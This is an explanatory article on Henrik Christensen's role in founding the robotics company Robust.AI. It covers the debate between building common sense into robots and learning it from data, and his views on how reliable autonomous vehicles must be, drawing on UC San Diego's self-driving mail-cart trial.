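# Henrik Christensen and the founding of Robust.AI

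## How Robust.AI was founded and what part Christensen had

Henrik Christensen is a professor of robotics at the University of California San Diego and one of the five founders of Robust.AI, a robotics company that began in Palo Alto, California, in 2019. The founders wanted to give robots common sense, meaning everyday knowledge such as that a kitchen probably has a stove. They believed the leading method in artificial intelligence could not supply this knowledge on its own. Two of them, Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks, were already well known for this view. Christensen was better known for other work, and his part in the company is less clear.

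Christensen had spent most of his career in universities. According to ThinkND's *Meet the Speaker*, he held posts at Aalborg University in Denmark, the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and Georgia Tech before UC San Diego hired him in 2016 to lead its Contextual Robotics Institute. UC San Diego's *Henrik Christensen* credits him as main author of the 2009, 2013, 2016 and 2020 editions of the US National Robotics Roadmap, in which experts from universities, business and government set out research goals for the field. He has also co-founded six companies. A speaker's biography, *Henrik I. Christensen*, lists among them Robust.AI, AeroScan, Intelligent Machines and ROBO Global, an investment firm that tracks robotics shares.

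The other four founders took the executive posts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University who had sold an earlier AI company to Uber in 2016, became chief executive. Rodney Brooks, the chief technology officer, had directed the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He had also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Rethink Robotics, a maker of factory robots that shut down in October 2018. Mohamed Amer, the chief science officer, came from the research institute SRI International, where he had led projects on machine common sense. Anthony Jules, the chief operating officer, had worked on robotics products at Google and had been chief technology officer of Formant, whose software manages fleets of robots.

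### The terms of the plan

Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data so that they find patterns nobody wrote down as rules. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. To teach one to tell beds from couches, engineers feed it thousands of labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the settings until the network's answers match the labels.

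In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules in a formal language ("a stove is a kitchen appliance", "kitchen appliances are usually in kitchens"), and the program reasons from them. Symbolic AI dominated AI research from the mid-1950s until the late 1980s, according to *Robust AI building common sense toolbox for robots* (Crowe, 2019), an article in the trade publication The Robot Report. Robust.AI proposed a hybrid approach that combines deep learning with symbolic AI or other conventional programming.

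The company meant this combination for edge cases, rare situations that a system's designers or training data did not cover. A robot arm that repeats one movement in a fenced-off part of a factory encounters few of them, but a robot on a busy sidewalk or in an unfamiliar home encounters them all day, because people, furniture and obstacles are never arranged in quite the same way twice. Axios' *Teaching bots how the world works*, the first news story about the company, used "edge cases" for these chaotic settings as a whole and described them as the startup's sole focus.

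### The launch in June 2019

Axios published that story on 5 June 2019, or early on 6 June according to The Next Web's *5 of the smartest people in AI teamed up* (2019), which is dated 6 June and says Axios broke the news "earlier today". Christensen announced the company in person at almost the same time, in a keynote at the Robotics Summit & Expo, a trade conference in Boston.

The talk was an odd place to launch a company. The Robot Report, which organises the conference, had scheduled Christensen in its advance programme for 9 a.m. on 6 June, under the title "What to Expect for 2020?". He was to describe how he and his colleagues had drawn up the Roadmap, and then discuss business cases and research problems in robotics. The programme did not mention a new company. It offered discounted registration until 29 March, so the organisers must have booked him by then, and he seems to have added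 the announcement to a talk he had already agreed to give. *Robotics Summit & Expo Presentations* (Crowe, 2019) lists the slides and video under almost the same title, but the organisers restricted both to attendees, speakers, sponsors and the press, who needed a password. It is therefore much less clear what Christensen told the audience about Robust.AI than what he told Crowe for the article that appeared on 12 June.

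### The product as Christensen described it

Crowe interviewed both Marcus and Christensen. Marcus explained the idea behind the company, which was building what he called a general-purpose cognitive engine. This was reasoning software that robot makers in many industries could use wherever surroundings change and a robot has to make decisions. Christensen provided nearly all the practical detail in the article.

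He said that Robust.AI wanted a prototype within 12 months and would start with 15 to 20 people to build it. The product would be an "AI layer" that other companies would license. He told Crowe that many groups were already working on navigation and gripping, and that Robust.AI would leave those to them and put its reasoning software on top. The company had not yet decided whether any customer would get exclusive rights. It was talking to many firms to find out which industries to begin with, and Christensen thought construction, last-mile delivery and manufacturing made sense. Home robots, including those that help elderly people, would "probably come much later" because margins there are very small.

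A job advertisement on the company's website, which The Next Web quoted, had a slightly different list: construction, delivery, warehouses and domestic robots. It included nothing about homes coming last. Crowe does not report Christensen mentioning warehouses, where many of the company's robots now work.

Christensen also explained how common sense would help a machine. A Roomba in a bedroom ought to know what the neighbouring rooms are, and a robot in a kitchen ought to expect a refrigerator and a stove. If a deep learning program cannot tell whether an object is a bed or a couch, it can use the room as a clue, since the object is probably a couch if it is in a living room and a bed if it is in a bedroom.

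Crowe did not report how the software would do this, but the standard method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before looking by how much better the image fits one object than the other. Suppose that living rooms contain twenty couches for every bed (an invented figure) and that the image fits both equally well. The odds then stay at 20 to 1 for the couch. In a bedroom with twenty beds for every couch, the same image gives 20 to 1 for the bed. Neither answer requires a better camera or a larger network. The robot does have to know which room it is in, though, and it will mistake the bed for a couch in the unusual home where the bed is in the living room.

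Christensen said that the company would first draw this knowledge from existing datasets for each industry and later build its own. It was pursuing alliances with other firms, of which he named only iRobot. "iRobot has a lot of data about the layout of homes," he told Crowe, adding that the founders had talked to Colin Angle, iRobot's chief executive, about possibly using some of it. Brooks was the obvious link, since he had co-founded iRobot and sat on its board until 2011. Christensen had a connection too, as Silicon Valley Robotics' *Henrik Christensen wins Champion Award in SVR ‘Good Robot’ Industry Awards* lists iRobot among the companies that had adopted his research. The plan was in some tension with Christensen's expectation that the company would reach the home market last, because the examples he gave Crowe, and the only source of data he named, concerned homes.

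### The money

Playground Global, a venture capital firm in Palo Alto, led the seed round, the first outside investment in the company. Crowe called the sum "substantial" but gave no figure. Playground also provided office space. Christensen said this was for 12 months and called the arrangement "a very good deal". He had also given 12 months as the deadline for the prototype.

The next round closed on 28 October 2020, nearly 17 months after the launch. JAZZ Venture Partners led it and Playground invested again. The Robot Report's *Robust.AI closes Series A funding to continue developing cognitive engine for robots* (2020) reports that the round raised $15 million and brought the total to $22.5 million, so the company had raised $7.5 million before it. The company planned to spend the money on developing its platform, forming its first partnerships and hiring. Individual backers included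 the technology investor Esther Dyson and Steve Blank, an entrepreneur known for his writing on startups. AIwire's *Robotics Startup Attracts Stellar Cast* also lists two advisers, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at Duke University who studies the safety of autonomous systems.

### Christensen's position in the company

In June 2019, Crowe and The Next Web both gave executive titles for Marcus, Brooks, Amer and Jules, but identified Christensen only by his chair at San Diego. Sixteen months later, The Robot Report's funding story listed a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a chief science officer, a chief operating officer and "Co-founder Henrik Christensen". It described Amer and Jules by their former jobs and Marcus as a professor emeritus, but used the present tense for Christensen's work holding his chair, teaching computer science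 and directing the Contextual Robotics Institute. The story quoted Marcus, Brooks, Jules and two investors about the company's prospects, but not Christensen.

Christensen most likely stayed a full-time professor and gave the company part of his time while the other four ran it. This is an inference, since neither he nor the company seems to have published a description of his duties. In his interview with Crowe, he spoke for the company on staffing, licensing, office space, target markets and negotiations over data, which a founder who had merely lent his name would not usually do. He plainly knew the business plan in detail in June 2019, but it is unclear whether he had drawn it up or whether he worked on the software. His research would have suited him to the software work. Silicon Valley Robotics, an industry group, describes his research as robotics and AI with an emphasis on whole systems,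 and MIT Technology Review's *AI mavericks want to build a better brain for industrial robots* introduced him as a founder who had worked on many industrial robots.

### Two accounts of the origin

Marcus told Crowe in 2019 that the company grew out of a book he was writing about the limitations of AI (*Rebooting AI*, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis). While working on it, he came to think that robotics was a good place to attack some of the hardest problems in cognitive science. Once he had decided to start his next business in robotics, he turned at once to Brooks. He said the two had "bonded over our skepticism over AI". In the parts Crowe printed, Marcus did not explain how the other three became involved.

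Seven years later, *Helping robots fit into the human workplace* (Winn, 2026), published by MIT's news office, gave a different account. It begins with Brooks and Jules, who had known each other since the 1990s, when Jules was a graduate student and their laboratories were on the same floor. In 2019 Brooks ran into Jules at a robotics conference and told him that he was thinking of starting a robotics software company. He compared it to a video game engine, the reusable software on which many studios build their games, but for training robots. Winn names only Brooks and Jules as founders and does not mention Marcus, Amer or Christensen in his account of the founding.

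The two accounts are compatible on the order of events, since Marcus could have approached Brooks first and Brooks could then have tried the idea out on Jules. If Winn has the year right, Brooks and Jules talked in the five months or so before the June launch. The accounts differ over whose idea it was and what sort of idea it was. Marcus described a scientific problem that still needed a business, whereas Brooks, as Winn tells it, was thinking of a tool for robot developers. Both descriptions fit the licensed "AI layer" that Christensen outlined to Crowe.

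Little can be inferred from Christensen's absence from Winn's article, because MIT was writing about its own people, a former student and an emeritus professor. Winn also left out Marcus, the company's first chief executive. Flagship Pioneering's *Brittle, Greedy, Opaque, and Shallow* presents the company as the work of a different pair, Brooks and Marcus, whom it calls "the two heretics". Each article focuses on the pair that suits its story. Silicon Valley Robotics' *Robust.ai wins Visionary Award in SVR ‘Good Robot’ Industry Awards*, from the company's early years, lists all five founders, including Christensen.

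In one account, a chance meeting between Jules, Brooks and Christensen led to the company. Jules described it in an interview, according to the published summary. This may well be the conference encounter that Winn describes, with a third person present. Christensen is likely to have been at a robotics conference, but the summary gives no date or place for the meeting, so the match is a guess.

Christensen does not appear to have published an account of how or why he joined. He spoke to Crowe about what the company would build, and Marcus gave the reasons for founding it.

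### His later connection

Silicon Valley Robotics described Christensen in its 2020 awards as "currently Co-Founder of Robust.ai", which indicates his status more than his role. A later biography in the University of Minnesota's *Speaker Series* also calls him a co-founder but does not describe his duties. A later profile by Temasek, the Singaporean state investment company that made him its first Fellow, covers his recent work on bringing robots and AI into Singapore's businesses but does not mention Robust.AI. No source gives him an executive title at the company at any date, and his shareholding, if he has one, is not public.

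ScholarLink's *Dr. Henrik Christensen*, a page on a website for people applying to graduate school, gives the only available dates for his time at Robust.AI, listing him as co-founder from April 2019 to October 2025. The start date is plausible, since it is two months before the launch. The end date would mean he gave up some formal tie in the autumn of 2025, but the page does not specify what ended or give a source for the dates, and neither Christensen nor the company seems to have confirmed them.

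## The case for common-sense software and the case for learning from data

When Robust.AI launched, its founders said much more about why robots needed its software than about how the software would work. Marcus called the product a "cognitive platform", but MIT Technology Review noted at the time that he had not explained exactly what it would contain. Most of the company's argument comes from criticisms of deep learning that he and Brooks had already made in papers, essays and interviews. Christensen contributed the example of a robot that cannot tell a bed from a couch, which is simple enough to work through in numbers.

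### What the company promised

The 2019 job advertisement that The Next Web quoted promised a platform that would make robots "smart, collaborative, robust, safe and genuinely autonomous". Cole (2019), in *What's New In Robotics?*, quoted a similar list from a TechCrunch report on the launch: "smarter, safer, more robust, more context-aware and more collaborative". That wording may have been the company's or TechCrunch's own. In October 2020 the company's funding announcement, *Robust.AI Raises $22.5 Million*, offered "more robust robots faster, with more layers of safety". It described the cognitive engine as software for building "semantically aware" robots, which presumably meant robots that can identify the objects and places around them.

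None of these texts promises "trustworthy" software. That idea comes from *Rebooting AI*, subtitled *Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*. The 2020 announcement uses the word "trust" only when it lists the book among Marcus's achievements. *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (Marcus and Davis, 2019), published in the New York Times three months after the launch, made the same case without mentioning Robust.AI. It argued that nobody could trust a household robot like Rosie, the housekeeper in *The Jetsons*, if it did not understand the basics of how the world works. A listing of the company from about 2022 by tGELF, an education foundation, promises "more robust and reliable" robots but does not mention trust either. Marcus and Davis were writing about whether people should rely on AI at all, while the company was selling robots that would keep working in more places,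 which a customer can test by moving the shelves.

### The argument

Marcus told Axios that for jobs such as delivering a package to any doorstep or looking after an elderly person at home, "you need robots that can actually think for themselves". He said existing robots are "more like automation than they are like autonomy", a remark The Next Web also quoted. That is fair for the jobs he had in mind, but plenty of robots already justify their cost in factories and warehouses by repeating precise movements. His argument therefore applies to new markets and has little bearing on the robots that companies were already buying.

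Homes and sidewalks also produce endless edge cases. Marcus used driving to explain the difficulty in *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, a 2021 Carnegie Council podcast interview. He said that most situations a car encounters are familiar and the software handles them, but it fails in the unfamiliar ones. Keeping to a lane is easy because engineers can collect a lot of data on it, but judging when to change lanes is much harder.

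The argument depends most on the claim that deep learning copes badly with whatever its training data did not cover. Marcus had said this about neural networks since the 1990s. He told the Carnegie Council that networks are good at interpolation, which means handling new examples close to those they were trained on, but very poor at extrapolation, which means handling examples far from them. In an experiment he published in 1999, infants listened for two minutes to nonsense sentences such as "la la ta" and then heard new words, sometimes in the old pattern and sometimes in a different one. The infants could tell when the pattern had changed, but the neural networks of the time could not.

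In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus turned this into a list of ten criticisms, which *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) summarises. Several apply directly to robots. Deep learning needs a lot of data, transfers poorly even to slightly different situations, makes little use of what people already know, and depends on the world being largely stable.

Marcus and Brooks gave Flagship Pioneering concrete examples. Marcus described a DeepMind program that plays the Atari game Breakout very well until someone moves the paddle up a few pixels, and then plays badly. He said it had learned which patterns on the screen go with which moves, but not what a paddle or a ball is. Brooks described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign because of a few pieces of tape. These failures were real, but each involved one network with one set of training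 data. DeepMind could have varied the height of the paddle during training. To support his claim, Marcus would need to show that in an open world there will always be something that nobody thought to vary.

Marcus argued that people manage in unfamiliar situations because they combine what they sense with general knowledge. If ripples in a stream looked to him like a car, he would dismiss the impression because he knows that cars don't float. Marcus and Davis pointed out that a young child who has never seen a cheese grater can work out why it has sharp-edged holes and where to hold it. They concluded that engineers should stop building programs that only get better at finding statistical patterns, and instead build programs that grasp time, space and causality "from the moment of their assembly".

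Marcus proposed a hybrid approach for robots. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), which he signed with the company's name, he called for AI that is "hybrid, knowledge-driven, reasoning-based". He objected only to relying exclusively on deep learning. "My critique is that it's just one tool among many," he told Crowe, adding that the company would use it. (Crowe's article also says the company argued that deep learning alone "is enough to move the needle", evidently a slip for "is not enough", since everything else in the article implies the opposite.) Peter Barrett of Playground Global, the company's first big investor, went further than Marcus did in these interviews and told Axios that reviving ideas from symbolic AI was "absolutely necessary".

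The weakest step in the argument is the inference from people to machines. People may rely on general knowledge, but a machine could manage in some other way, and Marcus himself told Crowe that machines "don't have to think exactly like humans".

It is also unclear how much of this argument Christensen shared. Crowe attributes the criticism of deep learning to Marcus, and Christensen has used neural networks in his own work on vehicles. Christensen described adding a layer of reasoning to deep learning that would help when a network could not identify an object.

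### The bed and the couch

In Christensen's example the camera image leaves the robot undecided and the room settles the matter. The image and the room can also disagree, and Bayes' rule covers that case too. The robot takes the odds from its detector, the neural network that names objects in the image, and multiplies them by the odds for the room:

odds of a bed = odds of a bed in this kind of room × odds of a bed from the image

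Suppose, again with invented figures, that bedrooms contain nine beds for every couch. Suppose also that engineers trained the detector on equal numbers of beds and couches, so that its output depends only on how the object looks. (If they had trained it on nine beds for every couch, it would already lean towards beds, and multiplying by nine would count the same fact twice.)

When the detector rates a bed and a couch equally likely, its odds are 1 to 1, and the room alone gives a 90% chance of a bed. Now suppose the detector gives an 80% chance of a couch. Its odds for a bed are then 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, and multiplying by 9 for the room gives 9 to 4, a 69% chance of a bed. The robot will therefore treat the object as a bed. If the object is a couch, the robot is wrong, but it would have been right using the camera alone. The detector would have to give a couch more than a 90% chance to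 outweigh the room.

On average, the robot still makes fewer mistakes. Suppose there are 100 such objects in bedrooms, 90 beds and 10 couches, and a detector that is always 80% sure and gets 80% of each kind right. Alone, the detector identifies 72 beds and 8 couches correctly and makes 20 mistakes. With built-in knowledge about rooms, the robot calls all 100 objects beds, which halves the mistakes to 10 but gets every couch wrong. This is awkward for a company that set out to handle edge cases, since a couch in a bedroom is a mild one. Marcus's stream example has the same problem, because someone who is certain that cars don't float will overlook a car that a flood has washed into the stream.

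The damage depends on how much evidence it takes to override the robot's prior knowledge. Suppose the robot drives round the object and gets a second, independent view, which again gives 80% for a couch. The odds of a bed fall to 9 to 16, and the robot now correctly identifies the object as a couch, with a probability of 64%. If it followed a strict rule that large upholstered things in bedrooms are beds, no number of views would change its answer. Using odds does not help if the robot recognises bedrooms by their beds, because the reasoning is then circular.

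### Sutton's case for learning

This arithmetic is the same wherever the nine-to-one figure comes from. A person could write it down, or a program could count beds and couches in a large set of floor plans. A neural network could also pick up the pattern from photographs without anyone stating it, and many researchers think this last way is best. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known argument for it. Richard Sutton, who is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward, published the essay on 13 March 2019, twelve weeks before Robust.AI's launch.

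Sutton's argument begins with the falling price of computation. Researchers usually work as if their computing power will stay about the same, which makes it seem obvious to improve a program by adding what people know about the task. This helps at first and satisfies the researcher. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available. Methods that can use it, which for Sutton are search and learning, then overtake the programs built on human knowledge. Those programs stop improving, partly because the added knowledge has made them too complicated to benefit from the extra power.

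Sutton supported this with four cases. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching huge numbers of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in the board game Go about 20 years later, though those programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later continued the trend. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but have since abandoned these for networks that learn what to look for.

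Chess is a particularly good counterexample to the inference from how people think to how machines should work. The losing researchers complained, correctly, that people did not play chess by brute-force search, but the programs that used it still won.

Sutton did not discuss household robots, but his reasoning applies to Christensen's example. A network trained on enough photographs of homes will learn that beds go with bedside tables and couches with televisions, because those things appear together in the pictures. It may also learn exceptions that no engineer would think to list, such as studio apartments, and so avoid calling every couch in a bedroom a bed. Sutton also rejected the deeper kind of built-in knowledge that Marcus and Davis would recommend that September. He wrote that the world is endlessly complicated, so researchers should stop looking for "simple ways to think about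 space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and build in only methods for discovering such things.

Some later research supports Sutton. According to the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson*, a review of 20 years of papers from a computer vision conference found "a strong adherence" to his principles. The article also describes a reinforcement learning study in which general methods for stabilizing training did significantly better than improvements specific to reinforcement learning.

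But his historical cases are less like robotics than they first appear. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself cheaply and without breaking anything, whereas a robot learns in real time, among furniture and people. Researchers also usually judge speech and vision programs by their average accuracy, which can improve greatly while a program still fails in the rare situations that Robust.AI cared about.

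### Brooks's reply

Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* on 19 March, six days after Sutton's essay and before the public had heard of Robust.AI. He thought Sutton had left out most of the human work. People had designed convolutional neural networks, which had been so successful at labelling images, to recognise an object wherever it appears in the frame. Brooks argued that making a network learn this for itself would require many orders of magnitude more computation during training. People also have to choose each network's structure and how to train it. Sutton had already granted part of this, writing that modern vision networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances".

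Brooks then came back to the stop sign. People know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, and they recognise red in sunshine or in shade, an ability called colour constancy. The network had not learned colour constancy from tens of millions of images. Researchers could collect better images and label them more carefully, but Brooks considered this "just as much building knowledge in" as programming colour constancy directly, with the knowledge put into the data instead of the program.

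Brooks's other objections were about the resources that neural networks need. A network needs an enormous number of examples where a person may need only a handful, and only very large companies can pay for the biggest training runs. Computing power on a single chip was also growing much more slowly than before. He estimated that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 watts for a human brain, so small robots were unlikely to be able to run such software. The slowdown has been less of an obstacle to training than he suggested, because a company that wants more computing power can buy more chips. The limit on electrical power still matters in a battery-powered robot.

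Brooks showed that people contribute a great deal to systems that supposedly learn everything, but Robust.AI needed a stronger conclusion. Designing a network to assume that objects can appear anywhere in a picture is a very general choice, which helps with beds, couches and stop signs alike. Sutton's warning was mainly about building in specific facts about the world, such as that kitchens have stoves, and there are an enormous number of these. One could accept everything in Brooks's reply and still think a robot should learn such facts from data.

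The first reader to comment on Brooks's post thought both men were right, but saw no obvious way to build in knowledge that excludes wrong answers without also excluding right ones. For example, nine-to-one odds can exclude the right answer when the couch is in the bedroom. The reader expected the best systems always to combine built-in knowledge with brute force, which is close to what Marcus was proposing.

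### Two points in dispute

People still disagree about whether data alone can supply common sense, and the answer may depend on the kind of common sense. Christensen's facts about furniture are the kind a network can learn most easily, because photographs of homes are plentiful. His example is clearer than Marcus's, but it makes a weaker case for building knowledge in. Marcus and Davis had harder problems in mind. In 2019 they typed "Did George Washington own a computer?" into Google, and none of the first ten results gave the right answer. Answering the question requires comparing the dates of Washington's life with the date the computer was invented. Language models now answer such questions routinely, having learned to do so mainly from text. This is strong evidence against the view that learning from statistical patterns could never produce that ability.

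Brooks has continued to object. In *The Myth Buster*, an interview on Robust.AI's website, he says that language models "don't know what's true" and won't until people can ground them in reality. A robot needs to know whether the cup in its gripper is full, and it can't learn that from text. Sutton's side can answer that cameras and touch sensors produce data too. The important objection is then Marcus's, that deep learning is "greedy" for data. He told Flagship Pioneering that translation between English and French works because the Canadian parliament publishes its records in both languages, and that there was no such collection for English and Swahili. Engineers have since begun to find out whether robots have enough data by using robot foundation models, large networks trained on data from many robots and tasks.

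The other dispute, which would remain even if data could supply all the knowledge, is over whether someone has to write it down explicitly. Marcus complained to the Carnegie Council in 2021 that developers could not search or check the contents of GPT-3, a large language model, as they can with a database, and so could not stop it from giving a certain kind of answer. The complaint is somewhat weaker now that developers can give such models instructions in ordinary language, which often work. But an engineer still cannot open a network and read off its odds for beds and couches, whereas explicit odds are easy to read and change. If a customer's bedrooms often contain couches, the engineer can change the odds favoring a bed from 9:1 to 2:1. The detector's 80% for a couch then outweighs those odds, and the final chance that the object is a couch is 67%.

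The drawback is that somebody has to know which figure to change, and Sutton would say the figures are endless. Christensen's plan to start with existing datasets suggests a compromise in which a program counts the beds and couches and stores the result where people can read and correct it. He did not tell Crowe whether the company would do this or have people write the facts by hand.

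## Christensen's views on how reliable autonomous machines must be

Christensen gave his fullest public answer to the question of how often a robot may be wrong in February 2024, in a lecture to business students at the University of Notre Dame on small self-driving vehicles for trips of up to five miles. He estimated that such trips make up 60% of all travel in the United States, according to the student newspaper The Observer's report, *UCSD professor speaks on autonomous vehicles for micro-mobility* (2024). ThinkND's *Ten Years Hence Artificial Intelligence Promise and Peril, Part 2* is a recording of the lecture with a transcript.

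### Fifteen minutes a day

Christensen told the students that computer scientists often go to conferences with systems that are 98% or 99% reliable and think that is very good. But a system that works 99% of the time "fails 15 minutes every day", he said, and nobody can use a car like that. He wanted "many more nines after the decimal point".

A system that works 99% of the time fails for 14.4 minutes a day. At 99.9% it fails for 86 seconds, at 99.99% for almost 9 seconds, and at 99.999% for less than one second. These figures assume that the car drives day and night. Christensen said he used his own car 2% of the time, or about 29 minutes a day, so at 99% reliability it would fail for 17 seconds. A driverless taxi that drives most of the day would come closer to his figure of a quarter of an hour.

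The share of time a machine works is an incomplete measure of safety because it leaves out most of what makes a failure dangerous. The 14.4 minutes could be one breakdown in a parking lot or 864 one-second lapses, any of which might come as a child steps into the road. The measure also leaves out whether failures coincide. If 1,000 cars each fail for 14.4 minutes a day at unrelated times, about ten are out of action at any moment and other traffic can go around them. If one fault stops all 1,000 for the same 14.4 minutes, the average stays the same but the cars block the city.

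The conference figures are often shares of attempts, such as the share of pictures in which a detector finds the pedestrian, and these don't convert directly into minutes. A detector that checks ten pictures a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them makes a mistake about every ten seconds, which does no harm if the car has stored the pedestrian's position from a tenth of a second earlier. A long run of misses is much worse, and low sun can cause one by shining into the camera all the way to a crossing. Christensen insisted that a car must still detect people at four in the afternoon with the sun shining straight into its cameras.

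His remedy was to combine sensors that have different weaknesses. If a camera and a lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, each miss 1% of pedestrians and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 times. But if half of each sensor's misses happen together in the same snowstorms, both will miss at least 0.5% of pedestrians, so adding the second sensor at best halves the misses. Christensen, who used to live in Stockholm, said he would like to show snow to Elon Musk, who thinks cameras are enough.

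### The mail carts

Christensen's group tested its own vehicles in 2019 by delivering mail on the San Diego campus. He told the students that mail gave the test a clear result because it either arrived or didn't. Delivering mail also made the project popular enough to get free parking. According to UC San Diego's *Self-Driving Mail Delivery Begins on Campus*, Scott Driscoll, who supervised student mail, sat behind the wheel as safety driver while the graduate student David Paz watched the software.

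The vehicles were electric golf carts. *Lessons Learned From Deploying Autonomous Vehicles at UC San Diego* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2019) reports that each had six cameras, a lidar and 16 ultrasonic sensors. Christensen said that neural networks and conventional programs together detected the things around the cart, and conventional programs then planned what to do. The planning software found a route on a map and followed written rules along the way. At a crosswalk, for example, the cart was to slow down, stop if it detected anyone crossing, and wait until everyone had cleared the crosswalk. At a stop sign, it was to stop for three seconds, work out which cars had arrived first and wait its turn. As of July 2019, the group had tried these rules only in simulation.

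Christensen called the trial a six-month test. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2020) analysed four months of it, covering 53 round trips and 89.9 km by one self-driving cart. On average, the safety driver took over every 380 metres, or every 106 seconds, and then drove for about 12 seconds. There were roughly 235 interventions, or four to five per round trip. The cart drove itself about 90% of the time, well below the 99% that Christensen later called inadequate.

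Not every intervention prevented an accident. The driver often took over where the cart had to pass between metal posts on one path, with about 11 cm to spare on each side. The average depended on where and when the cart drove. It went 414 metres between interventions in the summer but 283 in the fall, when the students were back. More than half of the route to one college ran along walkways and alleys without marked lanes, compared with about a fifth of the route to the other. Paz and his co-authors criticised California's public reports for ignoring such differences. Companies had to report how often a human took over, but many reports did not show whether five interventions had happened in 10 miles or 10,000.

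In his lecture, Christensen described where people had to intervene. Many interventions happened at left turns, where other drivers cut in front of the cart even when it had the right of way, because it was slow and looked unimportant. On a street of dormitories, cars parked on both sides left a single lane for both directions, and the cart could not tell whether anyone would enter from the far end. The third place was a pedestrian walkway that students used between classes.

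The carts also annoyed people because they came to a full stop at every stop line, which the law requires but Californian drivers rarely do. Christensen told NBC 7 San Diego that people honked and made "all sorts of bodily gestures". His team solved this by putting a notice on the back that told drivers to expect erratic driving. Students suggested programming the carts to roll through stop signs, but he refused. Rolling stops are a problem for anyone who wants a car to learn from human drivers, because the car will learn to make them too.

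### Gestures and twelve seconds

Christensen's carts could not recognise when a cyclist at an intersection was waving them through, and he said that traffic law would not have let them go anyway, so the cart and the cyclist each waited for the other. The carts also had trouble with roadworks, as in one of his pictures, where a worker held up a "slow" sign next to a stop sign and the cart could not tell which to follow. Researchers were still working on such encounters in 2026, when *When Stopping Fails* proposed driverless cars that interact with people rather than simply stopping.

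Human drivers may rely on cues from each other less than they think. For three months, Christensen's group had students drive around campus dressed as car seats, so that the cars looked empty. He said this made no statistically significant difference to how other traffic behaved, although many drivers believe they check whether the other driver is looking at them.

Prediction was a larger problem. Christensen said that a person can take up to 12 seconds to cross an intersection, so a car has to know what everyone nearby will do for the next 12 seconds before it enters. His group could manage six, which he called "halfway there", but the second half is harder than the first. If the car misjudges a pedestrian's speed by half a metre per second, its estimate of where they will be is off by 3 metres after six seconds and by 6 metres after twelve. People also change their minds. If a pedestrian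 can carry on, turn or stop every three seconds, there are 9 possible sequences after six seconds and 81 after twelve. (These figures are invented, but any forecast of this kind gets worse in the same way.)

### Maps made on the way

During the mail trial, the carts found their position by comparing lidar readings with the group's detailed three-dimensional map. A computer took about 28 hours to build a map for 3.9 miles of driving, and Paz and colleagues found that the software could crash when a map reached a gigabyte. Detailed maps also go out of date. Christensen said that Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had needed six months to map lower Manhattan, and that such a map was already outdated when finished. A map company near San Diego told him it could get to his campus in five or six years. When he returned to campus about a year after the pandemic closed it, one intersection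 had become a roundabout.

His group therefore developed carts that make most of the map as they drive. The cart chooses a route using OpenStreetMap, a simple street map maintained by volunteers. A neural network then combines the camera picture with the lidar readings and labels each part of the scene as road, lane marking, sidewalk or vegetation. The cart uses these labels to work out exactly where it can drive, because following a street map's direction to turn right could otherwise take it into a flowerbed. Christensen said all this needed less computing power than a cell phone has.

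Paz, Zhang and Christensen (2021) also gave a neural network part of the planning in *TridentNet*. They objected to planners that need detailed maps. They also objected to networks that learn to control a car directly from its sensors, because those did not transfer to other vehicles and sensors. Their program learned to propose paths from a simple map and had explicit geometric limits built in. It made small errors on recorded data, which is an easier test than driving on a busy campus. The intervention figures from 2019 come from the older system, so they can't show whether the new maps made the carts more reliable.

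### Certifiable AI

Christensen used neural networks heavily but did not think anyone could yet guarantee what they would do. He told the students that small markers on a stop sign could make a network misread it as a 30-mile-an-hour sign, so that the car would drive straight through the intersection. He expected great progress on "certifiable AI", meaning systems whose makers can show a regulator, with evidence, that the systems meet a stated safety requirement. Until then, he said, companies would not be able to deploy autonomous machines at scale.

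He did not explain what the evidence would be. One possibility is to drive far enough without a fatal crash that a dangerous system would almost certainly have had one. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate. An equally safe system has a probability of e^(−n/100,000,000) of driving n miles without a fatal crash, which falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. A company would need to drive that far without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its cars were at least as safe as people, and it might have to start again after a major change to the software. In 2020 Paz and colleagues cited a 2016 study, *Driving to Safety*, which found that such a demonstration would take tens to hundreds of years. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cites the same study to argue for finding other measures.

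Christensen said three companies had failed to provide guarantees: Amazon, with its sidewalk delivery robots; the truck company TuSimple; and Cruise. His group had worked with Amazon on certifiable methods and had tested TuSimple's trucks, so he may have had inside knowledge. But his explanations for these two cases have no support beyond his own word, so they are weak evidence for his argument.

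Christensen said California took Cruise's cars off the road because the company "couldn't provide certifiable methods". He also said that one of its cars had run into a person and that nobody at the control centre had called 911. He presumably meant the accident of 2 October 2023. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) gives a different account, in which another driver hit the pedestrian first and the pedestrian landed under the Cruise car, which dragged them 20 feet to the curb. California regulators later fined the company because they concluded it had been less than truthful about the accident. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

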